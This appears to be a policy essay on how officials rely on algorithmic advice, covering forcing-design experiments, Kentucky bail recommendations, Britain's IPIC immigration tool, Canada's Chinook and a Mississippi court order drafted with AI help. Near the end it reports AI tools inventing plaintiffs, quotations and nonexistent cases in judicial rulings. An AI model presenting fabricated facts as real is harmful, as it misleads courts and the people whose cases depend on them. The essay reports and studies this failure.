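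Some participants saw the recommendation and its explanation immediately, and others also saw a notice of the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. Three other designs forced some thought. In one, people had to click a button to see the advice. In another, they made their own choice first and could then change it. In the last, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. A comparison group had no AI.

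The researchers recruited 260 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analyzed results from 199. Each participant tried two of the designs. The table shows how often they chose the right ingredient to remove and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

| | Correct on questions where the AI was wrong | Followed the wrong advice | Correct on all questions |
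|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
| Advice shown at once | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people who used them still followed wrong advice about half the time, and they answered these questions correctly far less often than people who had no AI. The benefit was smaller on a stricter measure, which required people to choose the best replacement as well as the right ingredient to remove. On that measure, when the AI was wrong, correct answers rose from 3% to 9%, and the rate at which people followed its advice fell from 30% to 26%, a drop that could easily have been chance.

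Across all questions, the forcing designs did not significantly improve accuracy. One likely reason is that people did worse on the questions where the AI was right, which made up three-quarters of the total. Given that share, the averages in the table imply that people chose the right ingredient on about 72% of those questions when they saw the advice immediately and about 67% with the forcing designs. These figures are rough because the published averages are rounded and statistically adjusted. Some people probably rejected good advice, and some who had to click to see it may never have done so.

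A gain of 19 points on wrong advice and a loss of about five on right advice almost cancel out when right advice is three times as common as wrong advice. If the tool were right 90% of the time, the same changes would make people's decisions two to three points less accurate overall, even though forcing people to think would still protect them from the tool's errors.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Making a first decision was not clearly better than waiting half a minute, although the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference. The notice about the AI's uncertainty was not significantly better than the plain explanation either. No participants wrote a justification or expected to face questions, so the improvement came from the delay or the extra step alone.

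### Who benefits and who objects

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than advice shown at once (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but on average they did not like or trust these designs significantly less. The evidence of dislike is mostly indirect. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An agency that let staff choose their preferred screen might therefore end up with the one on which they missed the most AI errors.

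Buçinca and colleagues also used a four-item questionnaire to measure participants' need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort, and split them into two groups at the median. When the AI was wrong, both groups found the right ingredient to remove more often with the forcing designs. On the stricter measure, only the group with the higher need for cognition improved significantly, from 2% to 11%. The other group went from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance.

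Oddly, the people who enjoyed effort had followed more wrong advice to begin with. When they saw wrong advice immediately, they removed the ingredient the AI recommended on 77% of the questions, compared with 50% for the other half. The other half made more mistakes of their own (38% against 16%), so they often departed from the AI's wrong answer by choosing another wrong one. They were not better at catching errors, though counting departures from advice would have made them look more independent.

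People who enjoyed effort benefited more from the forcing designs, but they liked and trusted those designs less than advice shown at once. The others showed no such difference. The researchers suggest that people who enjoy effort less might benefit from stricter designs and accept them. They worried that a forcing step would otherwise widen the gap between the two groups. In a benefits office, an applicant's protection would then depend partly on which caseworker opened the file.

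### First answers that people have to defend

Having people decide before they see the AI's advice makes them think for themselves, but research on accountability suggests that it also gives them a position to defend. If a caseworker records "eligible" and then receives correct advice that the applicant is not eligible, changing the answer means admitting a mistake. A step that prevents overreliance on the advice can therefore lead people to rely on it too little.

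In the 1989 experiment, taking a position made people defensive only if they also expected to justify themselves. Among those who did, participants who took a position before writing down their thoughts wrote less complex ones. Among anonymous participants, complexity was about the same whether they took a position first (1.64) or wrote their thoughts first (1.56). This suggests that a provisional answer is safest when nobody will hold it against the person who gave it.

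That creates a problem for the idea, discussed in connection with *Loomis*, that a judge should write down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS pages. The record would be useful to an appeal court because it would be public and attributed to the judge, but the judge might be reluctant to change it for the same reason. An agency that only wanted to learn how much a tool influences its staff could record their first answers anonymously. That would remove some of the pressure to stick to them, but applicants could not use the answers in an appeal.

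Having people decide first also makes other studies of AI advice harder to interpret. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure, which typically means that people answer, see the advice and answer again. Researchers do this to measure reliance, but answering first is also a forcing step. People in an ordinary office, who see the advice from the start, may defer to it more than participants in these experiments did.

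Asking people for evidence against the advice avoids some of this, because they don't have to adopt a position of their own. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes earlier work in which asking people to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong significantly reduced overreliance. It also warns that too much disruption can increase mental load, worsen performance and reduce trust. The question is also one-sided, so someone who must always find a fault in the advice will sometimes find one in good advice, as happened with the AI devil's advocate described earlier. A form that asks for the strongest evidence on each side would assess the advice more fairly.

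### When the system explains itself

An explanation from the tool and a reason from the official may both end up as a paragraph in the file, but they have different effects, because the official can read the tool's explanation without doing any of the thinking behind it. Reviewing earlier research, Liu and Gao (2026) note in *Trusting the Tool* that explanations can increase overreliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. Tech Policy Press's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* adds that people need a good reason to check.

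In the Colorado woman's case, a hearing officer could check the explanation "Not homeless, because she stayed with a relative" against the 90-day rule in a minute. But a judge who is told "High risk, based mainly on criminal history" has almost nothing to check, because an accurate list of arrests can still produce a misleading score.

In the meal experiment, every participant who saw the AI's advice could also see an explanation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. These participants did very badly when the AI was wrong, which is sometimes taken as evidence that explanations mislead people. The result shows only that an explanation did not protect people enough.

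Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, compared explanations with the underlying evidence. They had 208 online workers assess an AI system that judged whether claims were true. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could click to read the two documents it had used. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, and another got one of the AI's uncertainty. For each of eight claims, participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

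Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right. Yet those who had an explanation opened the documents less often, although they turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. The more people trusted the AI, the more they tended to use its explanations rather than the documents. Wrong explanations that read well are therefore worrying, because they give people no prompt to look further.

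It probably mattered a great deal that the documents were in the same window, one click away. In an earlier question-answering experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, people had to follow links to outside sources and did so only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had also lightly edited the explanations for consistency and completeness, which nobody will do for a benefits office that produces thousands of explanations a day.

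The researchers made a change during testing that may be more useful than the main result to people who draft rules requiring reasons. They first asked participants whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. In the first three trial sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted participants to engage with the AI, so they changed the question to whether to use its prediction and added a five-minute limit. Three people are far too few to establish anything, but the observation suggests that the wording of a question can direct attention. Under Citron's rule, officers explain why they relied on the computer, which draws their attention to the computer more than a question about the evidence would, such as "Was she homeless under the statute, and how do you know?"

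Asking about each finding might work better than asking about the whole decision. Liu and Gao tried something similar on language models that looked for security flaws in computer code with notes from another program, some of them false. Telling the models to treat the notes as claims to verify did not reliably help. For one model, checking each note separately and then showing it the ones that had failed raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes gave false assurances, and did not lower accuracy when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. Because this study tested language models, it only suggests an experiment to try with people such as hearing officers.

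### What it would cost an office

None of these experiments tested Citron's rule. To test it, researchers would need to have officials write detailed reasons for relying on advice, then count the officials' errors separately for right and wrong advice. Few experiments in this area used professionals. In Raees and Papangelis' review, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and only two used people who knew the field or used AI. The more encouraging results on accountability came from students, not from the pilots or the advertising staff.

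The extra time these measures take is easier to predict. A 30-second wait on each of 40 files takes up 20 minutes of a caseworker's day, which many offices could probably spare. Deciding before seeing the recommendation loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save. For a hypothetical caseworker who needs 15 minutes to decide a file alone and five with a recommendation, deciding first on every file would roughly triple the work. Written reasons take time as well, and Tech Policy Press argues that time pressure and productivity targets already push people from careful examination toward routine acceptance. If an agency requires written reasons without lowering the daily target, caseworkers may write short, repetitive ones and spend less time on the evidence.

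People also find it unpleasant to have to justify themselves, though perhaps less than managers fear. Participants in the 1989 experiment who expected to justify themselves felt more nervous than those who did not (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale). They also enjoyed the experiment more, but a single conversation with a stranger is much easier to enjoy than a weekly review by a supervisor who can affect your pay.

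Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing designs only on the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, taking account of how uncertain the AI is. With the invented figures above, requiring staff to decide before seeing the advice on one file in ten would add about 20% to the work instead of tripling it. Picking the files where the tool is least certain would probably catch more errors than picking at random, but a random pick would give the agency a fair sample of what its staff think before they see the advice and show how often the advice changes their minds.

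## Reasons required only for rejecting advice in Kentucky bail and British immigration

When people have to write reasons only for rejecting advice, agreeing is quicker and easier, which can also change what they decide. Under a 2011 Kentucky law, judges had to give a reason to override the state's bail recommendation but not to follow it. According to the campaign group Privacy International, British officials who use an immigration tool also have to give reasons only when they reject its recommendation.

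### How a one-sided duty shifts a decision

Suppose, using invented values, that a correct decision is worth 10 points to an official, a wrong one is worth 0, and having to write reasons subtracts 4. An official who thinks some yes-or-no advice is 60% likely to be wrong can expect 6 points from rejecting it and 4 from accepting it, so they reject it. If they must write reasons for rejecting it, rejection is worth only 2 points, so they accept advice they think is probably wrong.

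Let *q* be the probability, in the official's view, that the advice is wrong. When the official must give reasons only for rejecting the advice, rejecting is worth 10*q* − 4 and accepting is worth 10(1 − *q*), so the official rejects only when *q* is above 0.7. The same calculation gives the other thresholds.

| Reasons required for | How sure the official must be that the advice is wrong before rejecting it | When the official pays the cost of 4 |
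|---|---|---|
| Neither answer | 50% | Never |
| Rejecting only | 70% | On each rejection |
| Accepting only | 30% | On each acceptance |
| Both answers | 50% | Every time |

More generally, if a correct decision is worth *v* and the burden of giving reasons is *c*, a one-sided duty moves the threshold by *c*/(2*v*). Citron proposed requiring reasons only for accepting advice, and Wisconsin does this in a limited form for judges who consider a COMPAS score. Such a requirement creates the opposite problem, because the official in the example would reject advice that they thought was 65% likely to be right.

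Requiring reasons for both accepting and rejecting advice removes the bias toward accepting it but imposes the largest burden. An agency could reduce that burden and keep the neutral threshold by requiring reasons on a random tenth of files, whichever way the official decides. The average burden per file would fall from 4 to 0.4, though most applicants would get no explanation.

The values in the example are the official's own. An applicant might lose their home through a wrong decision, while the official loses only the satisfaction of getting it right. The example also includes giving reasons only as a burden, although it might make the official think harder and so change *q*.

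### What Kentucky judges had to do

Bail sets the conditions on which someone can leave jail before trial. Someone who cannot pay money bail stays in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White. Police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested him in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

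From March 2011 to mid-2013, Kentucky used a twelve-question checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or get arrested again before trial. A pending case added seven points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A defendant with a pending case, no verified local address, a past misdemeanor conviction and a history of drug abuse would score 13, or moderate. If the same person had once missed a court date for a criminal traffic violation, the score would be 14, or high.

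Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer, who was a court employee, described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer could mention the defendant's risk level, but not the number of points behind it. House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, required the officer to state the risk level during the call. It also recommended release without money bail for low and moderate risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high risk defendants.

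The duty to explain an override was very light. Albright (2025) reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a judge could satisfy it by saying a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk". In the illustration, the burden of explaining might then be 0.2 instead of 4, which would raise the threshold for rejecting the advice only from 50% to 51%.

Following the recommendation would have required a large change in judges' decisions. About 90% of cases fell in the low and moderate groups, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4. The checklist only ranked defendants by risk, so the legislature had to decide how much risk was acceptable. By choosing 14 as the cut-off, it was asking judges to accept more risk than they had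 been accepting.

### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

Megan Stevenson was the first to study the effects of the 2011 law. The law changed several things at once, so a rise in releases could have had more than one cause. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. She used about 131,000 cases from a period when the scoring formula stayed the same. She left out offenses for which the new law required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because that change would have altered the mix of people in jail.

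Her closest comparison is between defendants who scored 13 and those who scored 14. They posed similar risks, but after June 2011 only those who scored 13 were recommended for release without money bail. Defendants just below the cut-off were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it.

Defendants just below and just above the cut-off differed in more than the recommendation. Judges heard "moderate" for those below and "high" for those above, and more of those above had past felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap in release rates at the cut-off was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points as the effect of the recommendation. Judges granted release without money bail to 16% of defendants who scored 14, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.

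This would overstate the effect if some judges had not heard the risk level before the law made it mandatory. To check, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the rest, she estimated that the recommendation's effect was between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or a 30% to 40% increase for defendants near the cut-off.

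A larger figure of 50% comes from a different comparison. Among all low and moderate risk defendants, releases without money bail rose by 15 points from a base of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants. That figure includes any effect of making the risk level mandatory. (McKay gives 50% for defendants just below the cut-off, as did an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), but the 2025 version lowered that estimate.)

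The estimates use less than three months of data from before the law, so the estimated gaps for that period are imprecise. Albright also had to assume that judges had used risk levels equally often at both boundaries. Still, the increase appears at every score from 0 to 13, and high-risk defendants had no similar increase.

Judges still overrode the recommendation very often, even though they had to give a reason for doing so. Adding 15 percentage points to the base of 31% gives 46%, so more than half of the defendants with a recommendation for release were still not released without money bail.

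### Whether judges avoided blame or effort

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted blame away from judges. Judges' mistakes are visible only when they release someone who then commits a crime or misses court, which gives them a reason to be harsh. After the law took effect, a judge whose decision to release someone went wrong could say that the legislature had recommended release.

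She gives examples from elsewhere. In New York City, judges reportedly said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a prosecutor faced calls for his removal after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. If officials are protected when they agree with a tool and blamed when they don't, they have a reason to agree even when nobody requires them to give written reasons.

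Albright gives good evidence against the alternative explanation that the recommendation simply told judges something new about a defendant's risk. She looked separately at people arrested for misdemeanors who had a score of zero. Their low risk was obvious from the phone call, but releases without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The data cannot separate the effect of blame from that of the effort of giving a reason, because the recommendation and the duty to explain an override began on the same day and applied to the same defendants. Both also disappeared at a score of 14. Albright's test distinguishes a change in judges' beliefs about risk from a change in the drawbacks of each choice for the judge, which include both blame and having to explain oneself.

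Saying "flight risk" takes a second, so effort seems a poor explanation for an effect this large. But justifying a decision aloud to a colleague may be awkward even when it takes only a few words. Judges may also have thought they should do what the legislature asked. Because "moderate" does not correspond to any stated probability, some judges may have taken the law as a sign that moderate-risk defendants were safer than they had assumed, though this would not explain the result for people with a score of zero.

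The differences across scores weakly suggest that protection from blame was not the only reason releases without money bail rose. That protection should matter more to a judge when the defendant is more likely to cause trouble, while the effort of saying a few words is the same in every case. Yet these releases rose by 14.8 points for defendants with a score of 0 and by 10.1 points for those with a score of 13. The rise also depends on how many cases at each score were close calls, which could easily hide a stronger effect of blame.

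Evidence from elections instead suggests that judges follow a tool to avoid blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a tool's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal soon after it. Blame is a greater danger before a vote, while the effort of explaining a decision is presumably the same. Rates of misconduct before trial barely changed, so following the tool more closely did not make the public noticeably safer. However, judges facing voters may just become harsher, whatever the tool recommends. Harshness cannot explain why judges in Kentucky followed a recommendation to be lenient.

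A state could test whether the duty to explain overrides makes judges override its recommendation less often. It would keep the recommendation everywhere, drop the duty in a random half of its counties, and compare how often judges overrode the recommendation in each half.

### Jail, race and the years after the law

A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia meant to reduce the incarceration of low-risk offenders had little or no effect on incarceration rates. This is compatible with Albright's result, because reducing money bail does not necessarily reduce the number of people in jail. Some of the people who avoided money bail could have paid it and gone home anyway. The brief also found that individual judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools.

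It is less clear how long the change in bail decisions lasted. The Intercept (2020) reported that releases without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory. Albright's 15 points are an average over about two years, so they could combine a strong early response with a weaker later one. Any protection from blame that a recommendation gives judges should last at least as long as the recommendation does. A duty to give reasons might lose its force quickly, though, if judges can meet it with a stock phrase, because a judge who has said "flight risk" many times hardly notices saying it again.

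The same recommendation can also affect groups differently. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release, and that judges elsewhere also follow such tools inconsistently across types of defendants.

This can happen even if the tool treats everyone alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges used to release 30% of both Black and white defendants without money bail. If they then follow a new recommendation for such release for 50% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants, both groups are released more often, but a ten-point gap opens. This could occur even if no individual judge treats the two groups differently, because the judges who follow the recommendation most often might work in counties where more of the defendants are white.

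Requiring judges to explain overrides could expose unequal treatment, but a two-word reason such as "flight risk" doesn't show whether the judge had evidence for it. To find a disparity, the courts would have to compare how often each judge overrides the recommendation for Black and white defendants with similar scores.

### The Home Office tool

The Home Office, the British department in charge of immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). A decision notice from the ICO, the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, quotes the department's description of IPIC. The tool applies "business rules", which include or exclude records that meet certain conditions, and recommends what immigration action officials could consider next. The department said this would save staff from searching for their next case and leave them more time for casework.

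On that account, IPIC mainly sorts a queue. Privacy International gives a more worrying picture, based on documents the Home Office disclosed. The training materials refer to recommendations about cases in the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens and their families stay in Britain after Brexit. They also refer to immigration bail conditions and to deportations, which the department calls "returns".

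Privacy International says that officials must give reasons for rejecting a recommendation from IPIC but not for accepting one, and argues that this pushes them toward acceptance. The group is campaigning against the tool, but it was describing the department's own materials, and the department's description of IPIC as a source of recommendations does not contradict that account.

Requiring reasons only for rejecting a recommendation matters more when acceptance largely determines what happens to the person. An official can then start an enforcement action without recording a reason, while a colleague who decides to leave someone alone has to write one. If acceptance only opens a file for a caseworker who then decides from scratch, a bad recommendation wastes some time.

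The design may have an innocent purpose. People who maintain a tool want to know why staff reject its recommendations, so they can tell which rules to fix. But they would learn only about the mistakes that officials caught. Officials would give no reasons when they accepted a mistake, so the tool would look more accurate than it is.

Privacy International submitted its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* to the ICO on August 18, 2025. The complaint covers IPIC and a second system, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. It challenges the large-scale processing of migrants' personal data, including the sensitive kinds that data protection law calls special category data.

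Requiring British officials to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation does not prove that they accept bad ones. But some evidence from the United States suggests that recommendations influence immigration decisions. Albright cites a study by David Hausman, who found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from removing the release recommendation.

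### When departure reasons improve decisions

A rule that discourages people from overriding a tool is good if their overrides are usually mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse when they overrode an algorithm than it would have done, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

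Judges' decisions also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the defendant. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, review the research:

- In New York City, pretrial release rates differed by nearly 25 percentage points between the most lenient fifth of judges and the least lenient fifth.
- When judges in Essex County, New Jersey, predicted whether 960 defendants would reoffend, the correlation between their predictions and what happened over the next 20 years was only about 0.2.
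- Louisiana judges handed out sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win.
- One study attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between Black and white defendants to racial discrimination.

Having to explain any departure from the recommendation gives a judge in a bad mood a small reason to follow it. In Kentucky, this requirement also countered the pressure on judges to be harsh, which exists because their mistakes are visible only when they release someone.

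Requiring reasons only for rejecting advice helps officials who overrate their own judgment but hurts those who judge it accurately. In the earlier illustration, an official feels 60% sure that the advice is wrong in each of 20 files. If that confidence is accurate, the advice is wrong in 12 files, and accepting it every time to avoid writing reasons produces four fewer correct decisions than rejecting it every time. If the official is overconfident and the advice is wrong in only eight files, accepting it every time produces four more correct decisions.

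A legislature can't assume that its tool's advice is better than a person's judgment. Ludwig and Mullainathan also describe algorithms that were no more accurate than the judges they were meant to correct, and others that produced discriminatory results. Judges have information that a tool lacks. Angelova and colleagues found signs that the judges who outperformed the algorithm made more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

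An agency could therefore improve the form by asking officials who reject a recommendation what they know about the case that the tool does not. An official who has just seen proof of a new address can answer in a line, while one acting on a hunch will struggle. If the burden of answering is 1 for the first official and 6 for the second, their thresholds for rejecting the advice are 55% and 80%. The duty then discourages rejections based on hunches much more than those based on knowledge. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, could give "flight risk" as a reason just as easily with or without such knowledge.

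An agency could also require reasons for the harsher outcome instead of for disagreement with the tool. In Kentucky, this would change nothing for low- and moderate-risk defendants, because a judge who departed from the recommendation was imposing money bail. But judges would also have to explain money bail for high-risk defendants, where they had no recommendation to override. In Britain, officials would have to explain accepting a recommendation to deport someone, but not rejecting it. They would then probably let some people stay whom a careful reviewer would have removed, which a government may be unwilling to accept.

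## Reasons drafted by templates or by AI in visa offices and courts

Making officials explain their harsher decisions helps only if the explanation records what they were thinking. Canadian visa officers can put together a refusal note from stock sentences in a program called Chinook. In 2025, a federal judge in Mississippi issued an order that an AI tool had helped to draft. The order named plaintiffs who had never joined the case. The refusal notes and the order all contained reasons, but it was hard to tell how far those reasons were the decision-maker's own.

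### What Chinook does

Canada's immigration department introduced Chinook in 2018 to speed up decisions on visitor visas, study permits and work permits. The program runs in Microsoft Excel and copies details from the department's main case system into a spreadsheet with one row per application, so an officer can review many applications without opening each file screen by screen. It can also highlight keywords and risk indicators that staff have chosen. For refusals, a notes generator offers standard sentences on the usual grounds. The officer picks some, can edit them, and copies the result into the main system as the record of the decision.

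The department told a parliamentary committee in February 2022 that Chinook uses no AI, contains no decision-making algorithm, and leaves the decision and the reasons to the officer. (The department has separate predictive models that sort some visitor visa applications.) By that description, Chinook gives hardly any advice apart from highlighting keywords, but its stock sentences make refusals easier to explain. Approvals rarely need much explanation, so having to write out each refusal would push officers slightly toward approving. The stock sentences remove most of that push.

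In an invented case, an accountant applies for a permit to study data analysis in Toronto. The officer must be satisfied that she will leave Canada when her permit runs out. Her best evidence is a letter from her employer promising a promotion when she returns. The officer refuses her with the sentence "The proposed studies are not reasonable given the applicant's education and employment history." That sentence would be the same whether the officer had read the letter and doubted it or had never opened it.

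The department has said it does not keep officers' working spreadsheets, so nobody can later check what was on the screen. Citron wanted an audit trail for this situation.

### The Canadian test for adequate reasons

The Federal Court reviews visa refusals under *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court of Canada decision. A judge asks whether the refusal is reasonable, meaning that its reasoning is rational and the facts and law justify it. The judge reads the reasons together with the file, and does not expect perfection or an answer to every argument. But the official must address the central issues and evidence, and must explain the decision more fully when it has severe consequences for the person. If the official left out a necessary reason, the court may not supply its own.

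Under this test, judges have generally not treated stock wording as an error in itself. In *Patel* (2020), Justice Alan Diner accepted that visa offices work under heavy pressure and can keep their reasons short, but still required them to respond to the applicant's evidence. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant for a work permit argued that Chinook had used AI to produce his refusal. Justice Henry Brown found that an officer had made the decision and upheld it as reasonable. In his view, AI's contribution to a decision does not determine whether it is reasonable. He also accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, although the department says that Chinook contains no AI. This suggests that a court may learn little about the software from one applicant's case.

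Brown's approach has considerable merit. Thousands of applications share the same weakness, such as too little money for the first year's tuition, and an officer gains nothing by describing it in new words each time. A refusal that states the tuition and the bank balance is adequate even if the officer chose the rest of the sentence from a menu.

The accountant's note would probably fail the test because it does not mention her employer's letter. A better note might read, "The employer promises a promotion but gives no salary, and the diploma costs three times her yearly income." She and a judge could both check that against her documents. She could also get a new letter that states the salary and apply again, whereas the stock sentence does not tell her what to fix.

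Under this test, the court still examines only the text and the file, so it can uphold a refusal the officer had already decided on if the officer adds two facts from the spreadsheet. It may also overturn a decision the officer thought hard about but explained with a stock sentence. If the applicant wins, the court normally sends the case to a different officer, who may refuse it again and write a better note.

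Courts review few refusals, because applicants need the court's permission to bring a case and usually need a lawyer. For years, many applicants received only a form letter and had to request the officer's notes. In 2025 the department began attaching the notes to some refusals, so those applicants can at least see whether the officer mentioned their strongest evidence.

### An order with invented plaintiffs

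When adding specific facts takes effort, their presence is a good sign that the writer gave the case individual attention. A generative AI tool can add such facts in seconds, and they may be false. In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, teachers, students, parents and others challenged a 2025 Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and universities. On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocked the law as the case continued.

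Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, lists the errors the appeals court later found in the order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties. It attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear there, including "critical race theory". It cited declarations from four people who, the court wrote, "may not even exist", and claimed without evidence that three institutions had already canceled programs because of the law. The invented plaintiffs were plausible and, according to Arrington (2026) in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, included the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University.

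The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version dated July 20 and took the original off the public docket. He refused the state's request to restore the original and explain what had happened. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he attributed the problems only to "clerical errors". In August he issued a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that blocked parts of the law and incorporated the corrected order.

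Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked about the role of AI. That October, Wingate (2025) replied in a letter to the courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used an AI tool called Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. He said somebody had then posted an early draft that had not gone through the usual reviews.

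By that account, Perplexity helped write the reasons but did not score anyone or recommend who should win, so the problem differs from a judge deferring to a risk score. Automation bias may still have played some part, for example if the clerk trusted the tool's summary of the docket, but Wingate's letter describes a failure to check anything.

### Whether the invented facts mattered

Wingate maintained that the errors had not affected his "core legal reasoning" or his judgment. This is as hard to verify as Judge Horne's assurance in *Loomis* that he would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS score. It is also doubtful for at least one of the errors. A judge may issue a restraining order only to prevent harm that would be hard to undo, and the made-up claim that three institutions had canceled programs was used as evidence of that harm.

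The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, heard the case on August 31, 2026. Legal Tech Monitor (2026) quotes Judge Jerry Smith asking whether anyone could be confident that the invented names and statements "didn't infect his ultimate reasoning". On October 22 the court threw out the injunction and sent the case to a different judge.

In an opinion quoted at length in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), Smith objected that Wingate had cut the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. Smith did not try to establish what had influenced Wingate, but he took the missing explanation as a sign that Wingate might have "substantial difficulty" giving up views that rested on mistaken findings. He wrote that after so much embarrassment, it would be understandable for a judge to look for some way to show that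 he had been right all along. Smith also thought that returning the case to Wingate would lower public esteem for the courts, and that the benefit of a new judge outweighed the burden of repeating work.

Smith's demand is more useful than the assurance that the Wisconsin court accepted in *Loomis*, because a reader can assess the response. If a judge deletes the support for a conclusion and the conclusion does not change, the judge should be able to say what else supports it. A good answer would not prove that the false facts had no influence, but having no answer is a reason for suspicion. It was also easier for the Fifth Circuit to be strict, because Wingate's order relied on false information.

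AI was not the only reason for the ruling. Smith also found serious legal mistakes, and complained that Wingate had accepted the plaintiffs' claims with "barely a glance at the arguments of the defendants". As with the accountant's letter, fact-checking does not fix this problem, because an order with accurate citations can still leave out the other side's best argument.

Smith blamed the misuse of precedent on the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent". He was being sarcastic, but he could not tell from the text who had done the reasoning. One colleague joined his full opinion, and the third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the last paragraph, which ordered that a new judge take the case. The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and it imposed no sanction.

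### Who caught the errors

The state's lawyers found the invented parties within two days, probably because anyone working on a case knows who is in it. Another invention lasted much longer. The corrected order cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of another federal appeals court. Mississippi Today looked for the decision in July 2025 and suggested that it did not exist, but the citation stayed in the order on which the injunction relied. In a passage that Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) reproduces, Smith wrote that the false citation came to light in his court at the hearing, more than a year after the order.

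A fake case in a list of real ones is hard to spot without looking it up. The corrected order still cited one, so either it did not get the usual checks or the checks missed the citation. Wingate told the administrative office that a second clerk would now review every draft, and that staff would print each cited case and attach it. This is a good rule because staff cannot print a case that does not exist. It would not have caught the invented plaintiffs or declarations, which concern the facts of the case itself. To catch those, the draft would need a docket number beside each factual statement, and someone would have to check the statements against the documents.

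After the correction, the state's lawyers also attached a copy of the original order to a later motion. Smith called the court "lucky" that they did, because Wingate had removed the order from public view. A visa applicant has no opposing party with a reason to read the officer's note, and is often the only person outside the department who knows that a statement in it is wrong.

Other judges besides Wingate have issued faulty rulings prepared with AI. MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* (2026) reports that a second federal judge also told Grassley that staff had used AI to prepare a faulty order, which had also skipped the usual review. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a state judge in Oklahoma who admitted that ChatGPT had supplied two nonexistent cases in one of his rulings. These cases came to light because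 someone noticed the errors. If an AI draft cites real cases and names the right parties, readers can't easily tell that a judge adopted it without thinking.

### Borrowed reasons and the guidance for judges

Judges have long issued text that other people wrote. Law clerks draft many opinions, and some judges ask the winning side to propose an order. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticized judges who adopt one side's proposed findings word for word, but still treated those findings as the judge's own. If the law tolerates this, it is hard to object to AI drafting merely because the judge did not choose the words.

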